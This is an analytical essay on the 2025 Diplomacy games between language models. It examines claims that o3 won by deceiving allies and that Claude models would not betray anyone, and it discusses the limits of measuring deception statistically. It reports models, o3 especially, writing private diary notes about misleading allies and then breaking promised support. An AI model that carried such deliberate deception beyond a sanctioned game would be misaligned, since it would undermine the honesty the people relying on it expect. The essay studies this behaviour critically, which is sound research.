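# The 2025 public Diplomacy games between language models, and what they show about deception

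## How Diplomacy works and how a language model plays it

Diplomacy is a board game for seven players, set in Europe in the years before the First World War. Allan B. Calhamer designed it in 1954, and it went on sale in the United States in 1959. Each player runs one country, called a power: Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey. The players bargain and form alliances, but most eventually break one because only one power can win outright.

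In June 2025 the media and software company Every streamed games of Diplomacy on Twitch in which large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, played all seven powers. Reports then spread that OpenAI's model o3 had won by deceiving its allies and that Anthropic's Claude models had lost because they would not betray anyone. These reports concern both whether a language model can deceive and whether it tends to, which are separate questions. Answering either requires some knowledge of the rules and of the information the models were given.

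### The rules, and what a promise is worth

The map divides Europe into provinces, and 34 of these are supply centres. Russia starts with four, the other powers start with three each, and twelve belong to nobody. A power has as many armies and fleets as it has centres, so it gains a unit when it takes a centre and loses a unit when it loses one. Under the current official rulebook, Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023), a power wins by controlling 18 centres, just over half. The game uses no dice, and the only chance is in the draw for countries at the start.

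Each turn represents six months. The players first talk for about 15 minutes, openly or in private. Each player then secretly writes an order for each of their units, and everyone reveals their orders at once. A unit can hold its position, move to a neighbouring province or support another unit, and a fleet at sea can also convoy an army across the water. Centres change hands only after the autumn turn. This version, with free negotiation, is called full-press Diplomacy, while in no-press Diplomacy the players exchange no messages.

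All units have the same strength and a province holds only one, so one unit's attack on another fails without support. A supporting unit stays where it is and adds its strength of one to the attack or defence of another unit, which may belong to another player.

In the rulebook's sample game, an Austrian army in Serbia supports a Turkish attack on Rumania in autumn 1902. A simplified version of that position has four units: a Turkish army in Bulgaria, a Russian fleet in Rumania, an Austrian army in Serbia and an Austrian fleet in Greece. Bulgaria and Rumania are both supply centres. Turkey orders its army into Rumania, and the Russian fleet holds. The outcome depends on the orders Austria has written.

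| Austrian army in Serbia | Austrian fleet in Greece | Result in Rumania | Result in Bulgaria |
|---|---|---|---|
| holds | holds | 1 against 1: the Turkish attack fails | stays Turkish |
| supports the Turkish attack | holds | 2 against 1: Turkey takes it | empty, but stays Turkish |
| attacks Bulgaria | supports that attack | 1 against 1: the Turkish attack fails | 2 against 1: Austria takes it |
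| supports the Turkish attack | moves to Bulgaria | 2 against 1: Turkey takes it | empty: Austria walks in |

Turkey cannot take Rumania alone, so it needs Austria's promised support to gain that centre. Austria gains no centre this turn if it only keeps its word, but it gains one at once if it attacks Bulgaria instead. The promise also helps that attack, because a unit ordered to move cannot receive support to hold. By agreeing to march on Rumania, Turkey has given up the best defence of Bulgaria. If Turkey had been suspicious, it could have kept its army in Bulgaria and supported it with a second army from Constantinople, and the Austrian attack would have stalled at two against two.

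The rules don't penalise broken promises, but the other players can, by refusing to deal with whoever broke them or by joining forces against that player. DeepMind's *AI for the board game Diplomacy*, a summary of earlier research with artificial players, reports that sanctions of this kind help keep such players honest. The threat of punishment deters players less as the game nears its end. A betrayal that captures the eighteenth centre wins the game, so the other players have no later turn in which to retaliate.

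### How a game can end

Renegade Game Studios list three ways the game can end besides victory at 18 centres. All the players who still have supply centres can agree to a draw, which they share equally. The players can also agree beforehand to stop after a certain turn or after a set number of hours. Whoever then holds the most centres wins, and tied players share the victory. The previous edition, Wizards of the Coast's *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2008), has the same draw but words it slightly differently, saying that the players may end the game by agreement and that everyone with pieces on the board shares equally.

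A draw is therefore a legitimate result, even though Renegade Game Studios' *Quick Start Rules* give the object of the game as a "solo victory". Neither edition provides for a draw that excludes a surviving power, so four powers can share one only after the other three have been eliminated.

The models may not have been told that a game can end in a draw. The short rules on Every's *AI Diplomacy* page mention only the race to 18 centres. The prompts that the software's builders later published do not mention a draw either, though they give the model the year in which the game will stop.

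### One turn through the software

A language model takes in text and produces text, so software called the harness describes the board in words and turns the model's replies into orders. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) describe the harness in *Democratizing Diplomacy* and print its prompts, the instructions that a model receives at each step. They published these prompts in August 2025, after months of revision, so the June games may have used different wording. This matters wherever a line in a prompt could push a model towards one kind of play.

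Each turn starts with a description of the board. Alex Duffy, who built the games, says in *How We Made AI Diplomacy Work* (2025) that the first version used long tables of every territory, unit and possible move. The tables grew each turn until games froze and the models made more or less random moves, many of them illegal. His team then rewrote the description in plain language. In the published version, each territory a model holds has its own entry, which lists the neighbouring provinces, the nearest foreign units and the nearest centres still to be taken.

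In the June 2025 games, Every let each model send up to five messages per negotiation phase, in any mix of private notes and broadcasts to all players. In the published harness, all the models write at the same time, so a model cannot answer a message until the next round. The negotiation prompt calls for "strategic messages to advance your interests". The standard prompts for play neither instruct models to lie nor forbid it.

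After negotiating, the model writes a summary in a private diary that no other player sees. It must record the results of the negotiations, its current goals and its intentions for the coming orders, including "moves you have agreed to in negotiations and whether you intend to fulfil them". The prompt includes a warning that the full negotiation log will not be available when the model writes its orders, so the model may then have no record of a promise it left out of the summary.

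This step is useful for studying deception because it records the model's stated intention after it makes a promise and before it acts. Human players seldom leave such a record. But requiring a model to write down every turn whether it means to keep its agreements also raises, every turn, the possibility of breaking them.

The same summary labels each of the other powers as enemy, unfriendly, neutral, friendly or ally, on a scale from −2 to +2. The model picks these labels itself, according to the conference version of *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2026). They are its stated view of the other powers, and it can call one an ally and attack it in the same turn.

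The model then writes its orders. The prompt for this step opens with the objective: "Control 18 supply centers. Nothing else will do." The general instructions include "Expand aggressively", and a later line discourages holds as wasted orders. The model receives a list of legal moves for its units, writes out its reasoning, and finishes with its orders in a fixed format.

That list covers a model's moves and the support its units can give each other, but leaves out the support they can give to another power's units. The model has to work those orders out from the map. In the example above, the list includes every order Austria needs for its betrayal (army to Bulgaria, with support from its own fleet) but omits the order that would keep its promise to Turkey. So honest support of an ally is among the easier things for a model to get wrong.

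In the benchmark games of Duffy and colleagues, the game engine rejected between 6 and 14 per cent of orders as invalid. When a model produces an invalid order or garbled text, or takes longer than 30 seconds, the harness tries again. If that fails, the unit holds or, in the negotiation phase, the model sends no message. The official rules treat human players similarly, in that a unit with an illegal order or no order stays put. The engine then works out all the moves by fixed rules, with no element of chance, and the next turn begins.

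### Deception, lies and broken promises

Diplomacy allows players to deceive their opponents. In the negotiations, players "may say anything they wish", as Renegade Game Studios put it, and neither spoken nor written agreements bind anyone. Duffy and colleagues say in their ethics statement that they set out to elicit betrayal and persuasion, but only inside a game with clear rules and limited stakes. Every asks on its page whether models built to serve people faithfully would keep their word in competition. That is a fair question, but bluffing in Diplomacy is not misconduct, because the rules allow it.

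Deception means deliberately causing another player to hold a false belief, for advantage. A lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes so that the hearer will believe it. The last row of the table shows deception without a lie. Austria writes to Turkey, "My army in Serbia will support you into Rumania", and the army does so. But Austria also means Turkey to conclude that Bulgaria is safe, and sends an Austrian fleet there. A lie can also fail to deceive, as when Austria makes a false promise, but Turkey does not believe it and keeps its army at home.

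A model can also say something false without meaning to deceive. Duffy and colleagues print a sample board entry for Venice that lists Tyrolia as an unclaimed supply centre, though Tyrolia is not a supply centre on the standard map. This may only be a slip in the illustration. But if a model playing Italy read such an entry and passed the news on to Austria, it would be saying something false in good faith.

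A broken promise is a stated commitment that the next orders do not carry out, whatever the reason. In an example from the rulebook, a Russian player lies to Germany that his army will leave Prussia, then orders it to hold. A German army tries to move into Prussia and a German fleet tries to follow it, but all the units stay where they are. Suppose instead that the Russian player had meant to leave but forgot to write the order. He would have broken his promise without lying, and the board would look the same, because an army without an order holds.

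A player can also keep a promise that was a lie when they made it. Austria might promise Turkey support without intending to give it, then give it after all because a Russian advance alarms it.

Broken promises are much easier to count than deceptions, so the usual measure is the betrayal rate, the share of identified promises that a judge marks as broken. Duffy and colleagues use a language model as the judge. It compares promises with the orders that follow, and its instructions treat a failure to give promised support as a possible breach, along with an outright attack. Duffy and colleagues describe the method as a way of "detecting and quantifying deceptive behavior". That description goes too far, because an invalid support order can raise the betrayal rate without any deceit, while Austria's quiet move into Bulgaria, about which it had promised nothing, could leave the rate unchanged.

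A capability is something a model can do under some conditions, while a disposition is what it tends to do across a stated range of conditions. Suppose that a model playing Austria promises support, notes in its diary that it will attack Bulgaria instead, and does so. That one game shows that the model can deceive, but it gives little evidence of how often the model would do the same with a different neighbour, from a weaker position, or under a prompt without the words "Nothing else will do". Measuring that requires running many games in which betrayal would benefit the model and counting how often it betrays.

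In one experiment, Duffy and colleagues told the model playing Turkey to win over six hostile powers, and in some runs they told it to do so by lying. Those runs can show how well a model lies on request, but not whether it would have chosen to lie, even if repeated many times, because the experimenters made that choice. A series of honest games also does not prove that a model is unable to deceive, since it may never have needed to or may have chosen not to.

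## The June 2025 games and the claims made about them

The games grew out of a discussion on X about testing language models by having them play against each other. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, and Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who had earlier helped build Meta's Diplomacy program Cicero, took part. Alex Duffy had a free weekend and wrote a basic version, which soon attracted researchers in other countries, according to *Launching AI Diplomacy*, Summify's machine-generated summary of his interview with the podcast Latent Space.

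Duffy was then head of AI at Every. His friend Tyler Marques, a developer, turned Duffy's first attempts at a display into a three-dimensional map that runs in a browser. The AI researcher Sam Paech helped rework the models' input. Every also credits Oam Patel and the team behind TextArena, a collection of text games for language models.

In the article that launched the project on 5 June 2025, Duffy says he wanted to know which models were trustworthy and which would win under pressure. He also wanted a test that people outside AI, such as his barber, would care about. The team therefore streamed the games on Twitch with music and a synthetic narrator. Duffy says 50,000 people watched live.

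### The entrants and the number of games

At the top of its project page Every writes of "a dozen AIs", but further down it lists 18 models, from nine developers.

| Developer | Models |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 |
| DeepSeek | R1, V3 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3, QwQ-32B |
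| xAI | Grok 3 |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3 |
| Nous Research | DeepHermes 3 |

Only seven models can play at a time, so it would take at least three games for all 18 to play once. Every has published different figures for the number of games. In the launch article, Duffy counts 15 runs, lasting from one to 36 hours. Soon afterwards, Katie Parrott wrote of "dozens of games lasting up to 36 hours each" in *Would Your LLM Ever Lie to You?*, a Sunday newsletter from Every.

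Both figures could be roughly true. The 15 runs might be the ones Duffy studied for his article, and the larger figure might also include trial games and games played after the launch. This is a guess. The safest figure is 15, because it is the only exact one and comes from the article that made the claims.

Those 15 runs were over before the public saw the stream. Duffy's article announcing the launch already reported who had won. Viewers may have seen similar play, but the claims about o3 and Claude did not come from the broadcast.

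Release dates narrow the period further for two of the models that drew the most attention. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, and DeepSeek released its updated R1 on 28 May. Unless Every had early access, Opus 4 had two weeks in which to play the games behind the article, and the new R1 had about eight days. (Every's list gives the R1 version as 0258, presumably a slip for 0528, which is how Duffy and colleagues give it in their later paper.)

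*Diplomacy Game Analysis* (2025), an automatically generated report dated 18 May, gives a fuller record of an earlier game, which was saved on Duffy's computer on 17 May. The players were o3 (Germany), Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Italy), Gemini 2.5 Pro (England), o4-mini (France), Qwen3 (Austria), Grok 3 (Russia) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (Turkey). The folder's name includes "germanywin_o3", so o3 apparently won. It is unclear whether this game was one of the 15 runs.

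The models changed countries between games. In a run that Every describes in the newsletter, o3 played Italy and Gemini 2.5 Pro played Germany. A screenshot that Duffy published, which may be from the same run, shows o3 as Italy and Gemini 2.5 Flash as France.

Press coverage would have given many readers a different picture. Gadgets 360 (2025) reported that 18 models had played "the game", but a game of Diplomacy has only seven players. Lacort and Alfaro, in the technology site Xataka On, mentioned several rounds but called Diplomacy "a 36-hour strategy board game". Thirty-six hours was the length of Every's longest run with language models.

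The June 2025 games were a series of separate games with changing line-ups, not a formal tournament. None of the accounts mentions a draw for opponents, a points table or a fixed number of games per model. Summify lists competitions and tournaments among Duffy's plans, along with matches between humans and models and a version the public could play.

### What the models were told

Every made the prompts and code public, so the instructions are better known than the results. But Every's accounts of the games don't specify which version of the prompts each run used, and the most complete printed set is a later one, from August.

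In the newsletter, Parrott describes the game as one in which "cooperation and betrayal are equally valid strategies". This is a fair description of the rules of Diplomacy, but the models may not have started from such a neutral position. The August prompt for writing orders set 18 centres as the minimum acceptable result, and Duffy writes that he was hoping "to encourage AI to strategize". A model that breaks an alliance under such instructions is still choosing how to pursue a goal that the experimenters set.

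Small changes to the wording of a prompt can have large effects on how a model plays. In later experiments, Duffy and colleagues tried a prompt with lines such as "HOLDS = 0% WIN RATE", and the share of holds among one small model's orders fell from 59 to 24 per cent. They used plainer prompts when comparing models, to avoid biasing the models' behaviour. If some of the June games used a more forceful prompt than others, part of the apparent difference in character between models could have come from the prompt.

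There is a similar uncertainty about draws. The models plainly talked about them. Firstpost's *What if chatbots do the diplomacy?* (2025), a retelling of the launch article, recounts how o3 won Claude over with the prospect of a four-way draw, and Summify describes one model as "too nice" and often willing to agree to draws. But neither Every's short rules nor the August prompts mention a draw, so the models could have picked up the idea from training data about Diplomacy.

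This affects how to read the claim that Claude preferred peace to victory. A player in a weak position does well to get a shared draw. If Claude thought a draw was available, its offers of peace may have been an attempt to get the best result it could. If the software did not allow a draw, Claude was pursuing a result it could not get, and o3 could offer it a draw without giving anything up. Claude's conduct would not show that it was indifferent to the outcome in either case.

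### o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and winning by deceit

According to the launch article's subtitle, the models that did best "learned to lie, deceive, and betray". "Learned" is misleading because the models played as their developers had released them, and the games did not train them. A model could use its diary to carry notes from one turn to the next, but it did not get better at lying from one game to the next.

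Most readers learned the results second-hand, because only subscribers could read the part of Every's article on how each model played. In its summary of that part, Firstpost calls o3 the "overwhelming winner" of the 15 runs. Gemini 2.5 Pro also won (once, according to Firstpost) by building alliances and then attacking quickly. R1 more than once came close to winning, and Llama 4 Maverick was surprisingly good at making allies and planning betrayals.

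The best evidence that o3 deceived other players comes from its diary. Firstpost reports an entry in which o3 wrote that it had deliberately misled Germany, then played by Gemini 2.5 Pro, and was ready to "exploit German collapse". In the newsletter, Parrott writes that for more than 40 game years, or at least 80 turns, o3, as Italy, told Germany it was an ally while working towards Germany's defeat. She also describes a game in which o3 ended Gemini's lead by organising a coalition against it, and then won.

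The May game contains a simpler case. In autumn 1914, according to *Diplomacy Game Analysis*, o3 repeatedly promised Russia that it would support the Russian army's move from Warsaw to Ukraine and keep its army in Silesia where it was. It then ordered that army to attack Warsaw with support from Prussia. Germany captured the city, gaining a centre, and Russia lost an army. A faulty support order could not have produced this result, because two German units had to act together against the promise.

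There is reasonable evidence that o3 deceived other players and that it won games. The subtitle suggests that o3 won because it deceived them, which is a stronger claim. This is plausible because one well-timed attack can decide a game of Diplomacy, but o3 may also have been better at planning moves, and we can't tell from the public accounts how much each contributed. Gemini's win doesn't settle the question either, because Firstpost attributes it to alliances and fast attack but doesn't say whether Gemini kept its promises.

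Other retellings made the causal claim more firmly. Tech Newsday's *Artificial Intellience Models Play Global Conflict and Diplomacy* says o3's success is "largely attributed to its capacity for planned deceit". A headline in the newsletter Natural 20 called o3 a "MASTER OF DECEPTION" and said researchers were stunned. Every had already made nearly as strong a claim on Product Hunt, a site where companies announce new products, where it called o3 a "master manipulator" that had lied and backstabbed its way to victory.

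Firstpost also misnamed the winner as "ChatGPT 3.0", probably because Every had listed it as "ChatGPT-o3". OpenAI released o3 in 2025 as a model that reasons at length before answering, so a reader who took the name to mean an early version of ChatGPT would have misunderstood what kind of model had won. The Firstpost headline has ChatGPT winning "a battle for world domination", and the article mentions 15 runs only further down.

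### Claude's reported refusal to betray

Every's descriptions of Claude's behaviour differ in meaning. In the launch article, Duffy writes that Claude would "often stubbornly opt for peace over victory", which allows for exceptions and presents the behaviour as a choice. In the newsletter, Parrott writes of the Claude models' "persistent preference for peace", then says they "couldn't abandon their collaborative instincts" even when survival depended on it. On Product Hunt, Every says that Claude Opus 4 "refused to betray anyone—even when losing".

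A preference for peace and a refusal to betray are dispositions, while an inability to abandon cooperation is a limit on capability and would take different evidence to establish. The retellings tended to describe an inability. Natural 20 reported that Claude "struggles with deceit". According to Summify, though, Duffy described Claude as too polite for the deception the game requires, which sounds more like a disposition.

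Gadgets 360 claimed the opposite, that each of the 18 models had resorted to lies, deceit and betrayal. Three of the 18 were Claude models, so this contradicts the claim that Claude refused to betray anyone. The most likely explanation is that the writer applied Duffy's general remark that the models had threatened and "even outright lied to one another" to every model on the list.

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, however, the May game gives some support to Gadgets 360's account. In *Diplomacy Game Analysis*, the model, playing Italy, apparently broke its word several times. By spring 1902 it had repeatedly assured Austria that their non-aggression pact was still in force. It then moved its army from Venice into Trieste, one of Austria's home centres. In autumn 1908 it promised Germany, played by o3, that the Italian army in Rumania would support an attack on Warsaw. The army held instead, and the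 attack failed. The same thing happened a year later, when Italy was also talking to Turkey about working together against Germany.

The two failures at Warsaw could have been mistakes, since an army whose support order is faulty also ends up holding. The talks with Turkey make that less likely for the second. The attack on Trieste is harder to explain as an error, because Claude had to order its army into a province it had promised to leave alone. Without the diary, though, we cannot tell whether Claude was lying when it reassured Austria or changed its mind afterwards.

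The report is unreliable on such matters. Its descriptions read like the work of a language model, and some are poor. One entry received the top score of 10 as a betrayal, but its claim that Italy had an alliance with Austria is based on the phrase "erstwhile Habsburg ally". It also dates Italy's attack to the winter of 1907, when players can only add or remove units. The Trieste and Warsaw entries are more convincing because they compare a specific promise with a specific order.

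The May game therefore counts against the broad claim that Claude models would not betray anyone. It does not test the narrower claim about Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had not yet released. But even in the best-known story about Claude in these games, Claude abandons an ally, though it may have thought it was making peace. In Firstpost's account, Claude began as Gemini's ally and switched sides when o3 proposed the draw, and o3 later eliminated Claude.

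### DeepSeek R1's threat

Duffy opens the launch article with a message from R1: "Your fleet will burn in the Black Sea tonight." He comments that the model had decided, "unprompted", that aggression was the best course. According to the newsletter, R1 sent the message at the start of a game. The message is weak evidence about deception, because a threat that the player means to carry out is not a lie and, if anything, warns the opponent.

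The threat was also partly for show. If R1 sent the message before the first moves, it could not have carried out the threat that turn. Russia starts with a fleet at Sevastopol and Turkey with one at Ankara, both on the Black Sea. If both fleets try to enter the sea on the first turn, neither gets in. Driving a fleet out of the sea takes two fleets working together, and neither country has a second one within reach.

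"Unprompted" probably means that nobody had asked R1 to threaten anyone. R1 was still playing a war game in which its aim was to capture territory, so the game itself was a cue for aggression. Duffy also describes R1 as leaning "into role-play", which fits the message better than a calculated decision does.

Firstpost went further than Duffy. It compared R1 to China's "wolf warrior" diplomats, who are known for their combative public statements, and wrote in a heading that the model had resorted "to outright violence". The comparison implies that R1 was aggressive because its developer is Chinese. But Parrott says in the newsletter that R1 tended to change its personality depending on the country it was playing. If so, its role in the game may explain its tone better than its developer's nationality does. Qwen's QwQ-32B, also from a Chinese company, behaved quite differently. Parrott writes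 that, as England, it sent 300-word diplomatic messages and thought so hard about its position that other players eliminated it early.

### Missing results and the organisers' interests

The public accounts of the June 2025 games do not include a table of results. Firstpost's summary reports that o3 won many games and Gemini won one, but the accounts give no other win counts. They also do not give the number of games each model played, and without that a count of wins would mean little. If Every had evenly shared out the 105 places in the fifteen seven-player games, each model would have played about six times, but o3 may have played far more often than DeepHermes 3. For most games, the accounts also leave out which country each model played, which matters because some countries are easier to defend than others.

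It is unclear how many games reached 18 centres. Some may have stopped at a set year, as the published software allows, and others may have broken down. Early versions froze mid-move, and Duffy does not say whether any of the 15 runs had such problems. If Every left out unfinished games or counted their leaders as winners, that would change what "won" means in the headline.

Every did not explain how it chose the highlights, but the May game shows how easily a selection can favour betrayal. The software identified 228 notable moments in that game: 101 collaborations, 84 betrayals and 43 cases of a power playing both sides. It then ranked the ten "most interesting", of which seven were betrayals and one was a collaboration. A reader who saw just the top ten would conclude that the models spent most of the game betraying each other, although collaboration was the largest group.

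The organisers had ordinary commercial reasons to prefer a good story. Every sells subscriptions, its own software and AI training for companies, and it advertised its email and file-tidying apps in the middle of the launch article. Duffy says that making the project "as engaging and approachable as possible" was a priority. These incentives may have influenced which episodes the company chose to highlight, but nothing in the record suggests that anyone interfered with the play.

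By August 2025 Duffy and Marques had joined the company Good Start Labs, which they list as their affiliation in the later paper. OpenAI, which makes o3, helped supply free model access for that research, as did Cohere and the model-access service OpenRouter. Duffy and colleagues disclose this support and say that the funders had no part in the study's design, analysis or the decision to publish. Their statement covers the research in the paper, and they do not say in it who paid for the June games.

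Duffy also planned to add a data viewer to the project, according to Summify. The code is already public, so outsiders can run new games and test the claims. To check Every's account of the original 15 runs, they would need the saved games, with each model's messages, diary and orders.

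## What a few games can prove

If Every divided the places evenly, each model played roughly six games. Even a full set of transcripts from the 15 runs would therefore settle only some claims about the models.

### Capability and disposition

If o3's capture of Warsaw in the May game was deliberate deception, it shows that o3 can deceive another model in Diplomacy, at least as Germany and in that harness. Later honest games would not change that. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, call results like this lower bounds, because the system can do at least this much. They add that it is unclear how far a capability carries over from one setting to another. Fooling Grok 3, which played Russia, doesn't show that o3 could fool an experienced human player.

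A game in which a model deceives no one does not set an upper limit on its ability to deceive. Barnett and Thiergart give an example from computer security. In one test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5 per cent of a set of common memory flaws. Other researchers then gave the same model better tools and procedures, and it exploited 71 per cent at the first attempt and all of them when allowed several tries. Claude Opus 4 might likewise never deceive anyone under Every's prompt but do so easily under another.

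Failure to deceive is still some evidence that a model can't. If researchers ordered a model to lie in hundreds of games, under many different prompts, and no lie worked, inability would be the most likely explanation. But as far as the public accounts show, nobody asked Claude to lie in the June games, so we can infer little from its honesty there about its ability to deceive.

A disposition is a rate, so it depends on which situations are counted. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) calls a disposition a "propensity" and warns that a single score for one shifts with the mix of situations in the test. Suppose a model betrays an ally in 80 per cent of games where betrayal would win outright and in 10 per cent of other games. The model's betrayal rate is 45 per cent if half the test games offer such a win, but 17 per cent if only a tenth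 do.

They also warn that these scores can confuse propensity with capability. A model that often writes invalid orders will carry out few successful attacks on its allies, even if it often tries to betray them. For their own tests, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues wrote easy questions, so that a wrong answer would usually reflect a bias rather than a lack of skill. An equivalent test in Diplomacy would use a position like the Austrian one in Serbia, where the harness lists every order that the betrayal requires.

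A model's success also doesn't reveal its disposition. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues propose a mathematical model in which a system does best when its propensity lies within a certain band, and too little or too much of it causes failure. They tested traits such as risk aversion, not deception, but the idea fits Diplomacy well. A player who never breaks an alliance will struggle to reach 18 centres, while one who breaks every alliance soon has no one to support its attacks. A model could therefore win often while betraying its allies only occasionally.

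### Counting wins

The published results are incomplete, so the calculations in the rest of this section are illustrations. They assume that each model plays six games and, for now, that every game has a winner and the seven countries are equally good to play.

A player of average strength then wins each game with probability 1/7, or about 14 per cent. The chance of exactly *k* wins in six games is C(6, *k*) × (1/7)^*k* × (6/7)^(6−*k*), where C(6, *k*) is the number of ways to choose the *k* winning games. The middle column below adds these up for one model picked before the games began. The last column gives the chance that at least one of 18 equally strong models does as well.

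| Wins in six games | One model, picked beforehand | At least one of 18 equal models |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 21% | 98% |
| 3 or more | 4% | 54% |
| 4 or more | 0.5% | 8% |
| 5 or more | 0.03% | 0.6% |

Three wins in six would be unusual for a model that someone had singled out in advance. But o3 drew attention because it won, and in a field of 18 identical models there is a roughly even chance that one of them will do that well by luck. (The last column treats the models' results as independent. They aren't quite, since a game has only one winner, but the chance for three wins stays not far from one half.)

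Five wins in six would be very hard to explain by luck. But if o3 played in all 15 runs and won five, an average player would do at least as well about 5 per cent of the time.

Another way to weigh the wins is to compare two hypotheses, that o3 is an average player, who wins 1/7 of games, and that it is strong enough to win half. Each win is 3.5 times as likely if o3 is strong (1/2 divided by 1/7). Each loss is evidence that o3 is average, because an average player loses 6/7 of the time and the strong one only half. Together, three wins and three losses favour "strong" by about 8.5 to 1. A reader who heard only about the wins would put the odds at about 43 to 1.

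Odds of 8.5 to 1 are useful evidence, but they may not be enough to change a reasonable person's mind. Someone who expected just one of the 18 models to win half its games would start at 17 to 1 against that model being o3. After o3's three wins in six, that person should still put the odds at 2 to 1 against. Gemini 2.5 Pro won once, according to Firstpost, and a record of one win and five losses is about four times as likely for an average model as for one that wins half its games.

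Error bars show the same uncertainty as a range. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) urges researchers to report a standard error with every score. For a share *p* of successes in *n* independent trials, the standard error is √(*p*(1−*p*)/*n*), and the usual 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of *p*. Three wins in six games give a standard error of 20 percentage points and an interval from 10 to 90 per cent.

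That formula depends on the central limit theorem, which describes how averages behave in large samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested it in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, using simulated results with known true values. Even with 100 questions, the 95 per cent intervals contained the true value only 92.5 per cent of the time. For small samples they recommend Bayesian intervals or the older Wilson interval. Three wins in six give a Wilson interval from 19 to 81 per cent, so the player could still be anything from a little better than average to almost unbeatable.

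A recent poker experiment shows how slowly such ranges narrow. *Poker Arena* (Singla, Garg and Singh, 2026) entered the same seven models in 50 tournaments. Claude Opus 4.6 came first 14 times and Kimi K2 three times, against an average of about seven. If all seven models were equally good, any given one would have less than a 1 per cent chance of coming first 14 or more times, but there would be about a 6 per cent chance that at least one of them would. Claude also won by far the most chips, which strengthens the case that it was the best player. Singla and colleagues call the result among the mid-ranked models "statistically a tie". Poker involves more luck than Diplomacy, but each poker model also played about eight times as many games as a typical model in the June runs.

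### Counting games without a betrayal

If Claude Opus 4, which reportedly refused to betray anyone, played six games without betraying anyone, the standard formula would give a standard error of zero, as though six games had proved that the model never betrays. Bowyer and colleagues point out that this flaw appears whenever a model gets everything right or everything wrong.

A better method is to find the highest betrayal rate at which six clean games would still be plausible. If the model betrays someone in a share *p* of games, the chance of six clean games is (1−*p*)^6. That chance falls to 5 per cent when *p* is 39 per cent. A model that betrays an ally in more than a third of its games could therefore still produce the record Claude became known for. The upper limit on *p* falls slowly as the number of clean games grows.

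| Games without a betrayal | Highest betrayal rate within the 95% bound |
|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

These figures assume that the model had a real opportunity to betray someone in every game. A power that loses most of its centres early may never get one. If only three of the six games offered a worthwhile betrayal, the bound rises to 63 per cent. Claude's reported lack of success makes this a real possibility, and the public accounts do not show how often it could have gained by attacking an ally.

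Pooling the three Claude models would give 18 games and lower the bound to 15 per cent, but only if all three had the same disposition and none of them betrayed anyone. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's attack on Trieste in the May game casts doubt on the second condition. One clear exception is enough to refute a claim that a model never does something.

### Many decisions in one game

It is reasonable to count six games rather than the dozens of promises and orders in each, because decisions within a game are not independent. The model faces the same neighbours throughout and carries its plans forward in its diary. Every's newsletter describes o3 deceiving Germany for 40 game years, which may reflect 80 separate decisions to lie or a single one that o3 kept to.

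Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, which Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, traces to a 1965 work on survey sampling by Kish. If *n* decisions come in groups of *m*, and *r* measures how alike decisions in the same group are, then

effective sample = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*).

Every decision counts in full when *r* is 0, and each game counts as a single observation when *r* is 1. If *r* is 0.5, the 120 decisions in three games of 40 decisions each are equivalent to 120 / (1 + 39 × 0.5), or about six, independent decisions.

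Longer games would hardly help. With three games and the same *r*, the effective sample can never exceed six, even with a thousand decisions per game. If the 120 decisions came from 30 games, four from each, they would count as 48 independent decisions. For the same reason, a record of 240 kept promises over six games is much weaker evidence than it seems. If the promises were treated as independent, the estimated rate of broken ones would be no more than about 1 per cent. After the correction, they count as about 12 independent promises, and the true rate could be above 20 per cent.

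This problem affects ordinary tests of language models too. Miller looked at a reading test that asks many questions about each passage. Accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error, so the test provided only about as much information as one with a ninth as many independent questions.

Qiu ran a direct test with school mathematics problems generated from templates. When 100 problems came from 100 different templates, a model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points across repeated draws of problems. With ten problems from each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, and ordinary 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the model's true score only about half the time.

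The size of the correction depends on *r*, which researchers have to measure. Qiu found a value of about 0.74 for the mathematics templates but 0.04 for programming tasks from the same software project. The value of 0.5 for Diplomacy is a guess, and researchers can't get a better one from a single game, because it gives no information about how much games differ from one another. When Qiu took 40 programming tasks from one project and estimated the uncertainty by resampling whole projects, the intervals never contained the right answer.

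### Countries, opponents and highlights

The countries in Diplomacy are not equally strong. Italy, for instance, has a poor reputation. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) includes a commentary on a game in which a program played Italy, and the commentator concludes that the program was "rubbish at Italy", like most human players.

Even modest differences in strength between countries can change the calculations. Suppose an average player wins 20 per cent of games with a strong country and 8 per cent with a weak one. The chance of winning at least three games in six is about 10 per cent if the player always has the strong country and under 1 per cent if they always have the weak one. The models changed countries between games, which reduces this effect, but no model can play all seven countries in six games.

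Results also depend on the opponents. Duffy and colleagues found that Kimi-K2 played aggressively against weak opponents and became much more restrained against strong ones. A count of its threats or attacks would therefore partly measure how strong its opponents were. *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogame* (2026) compares 12 combinations of model and software in several board games. In Splendor, the two-player and three-player rankings were almost unrelated, but in Brass they were fairly similar. The opponents also changed between the two-player and three-player games, so the number of players may not be the only cause.

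*SocialGym* (2026) provides contrary evidence. It rates models on 18 competitive games, with about 3,700 score comparisons for each model. Recalculating each rating using only strong, only middling or only weak opponents changed the ratings little. Opponents may therefore matter less to an overall rating when there is a great deal of data and the method allows for their strength. The accounts of the June games have neither that much data nor such a method.

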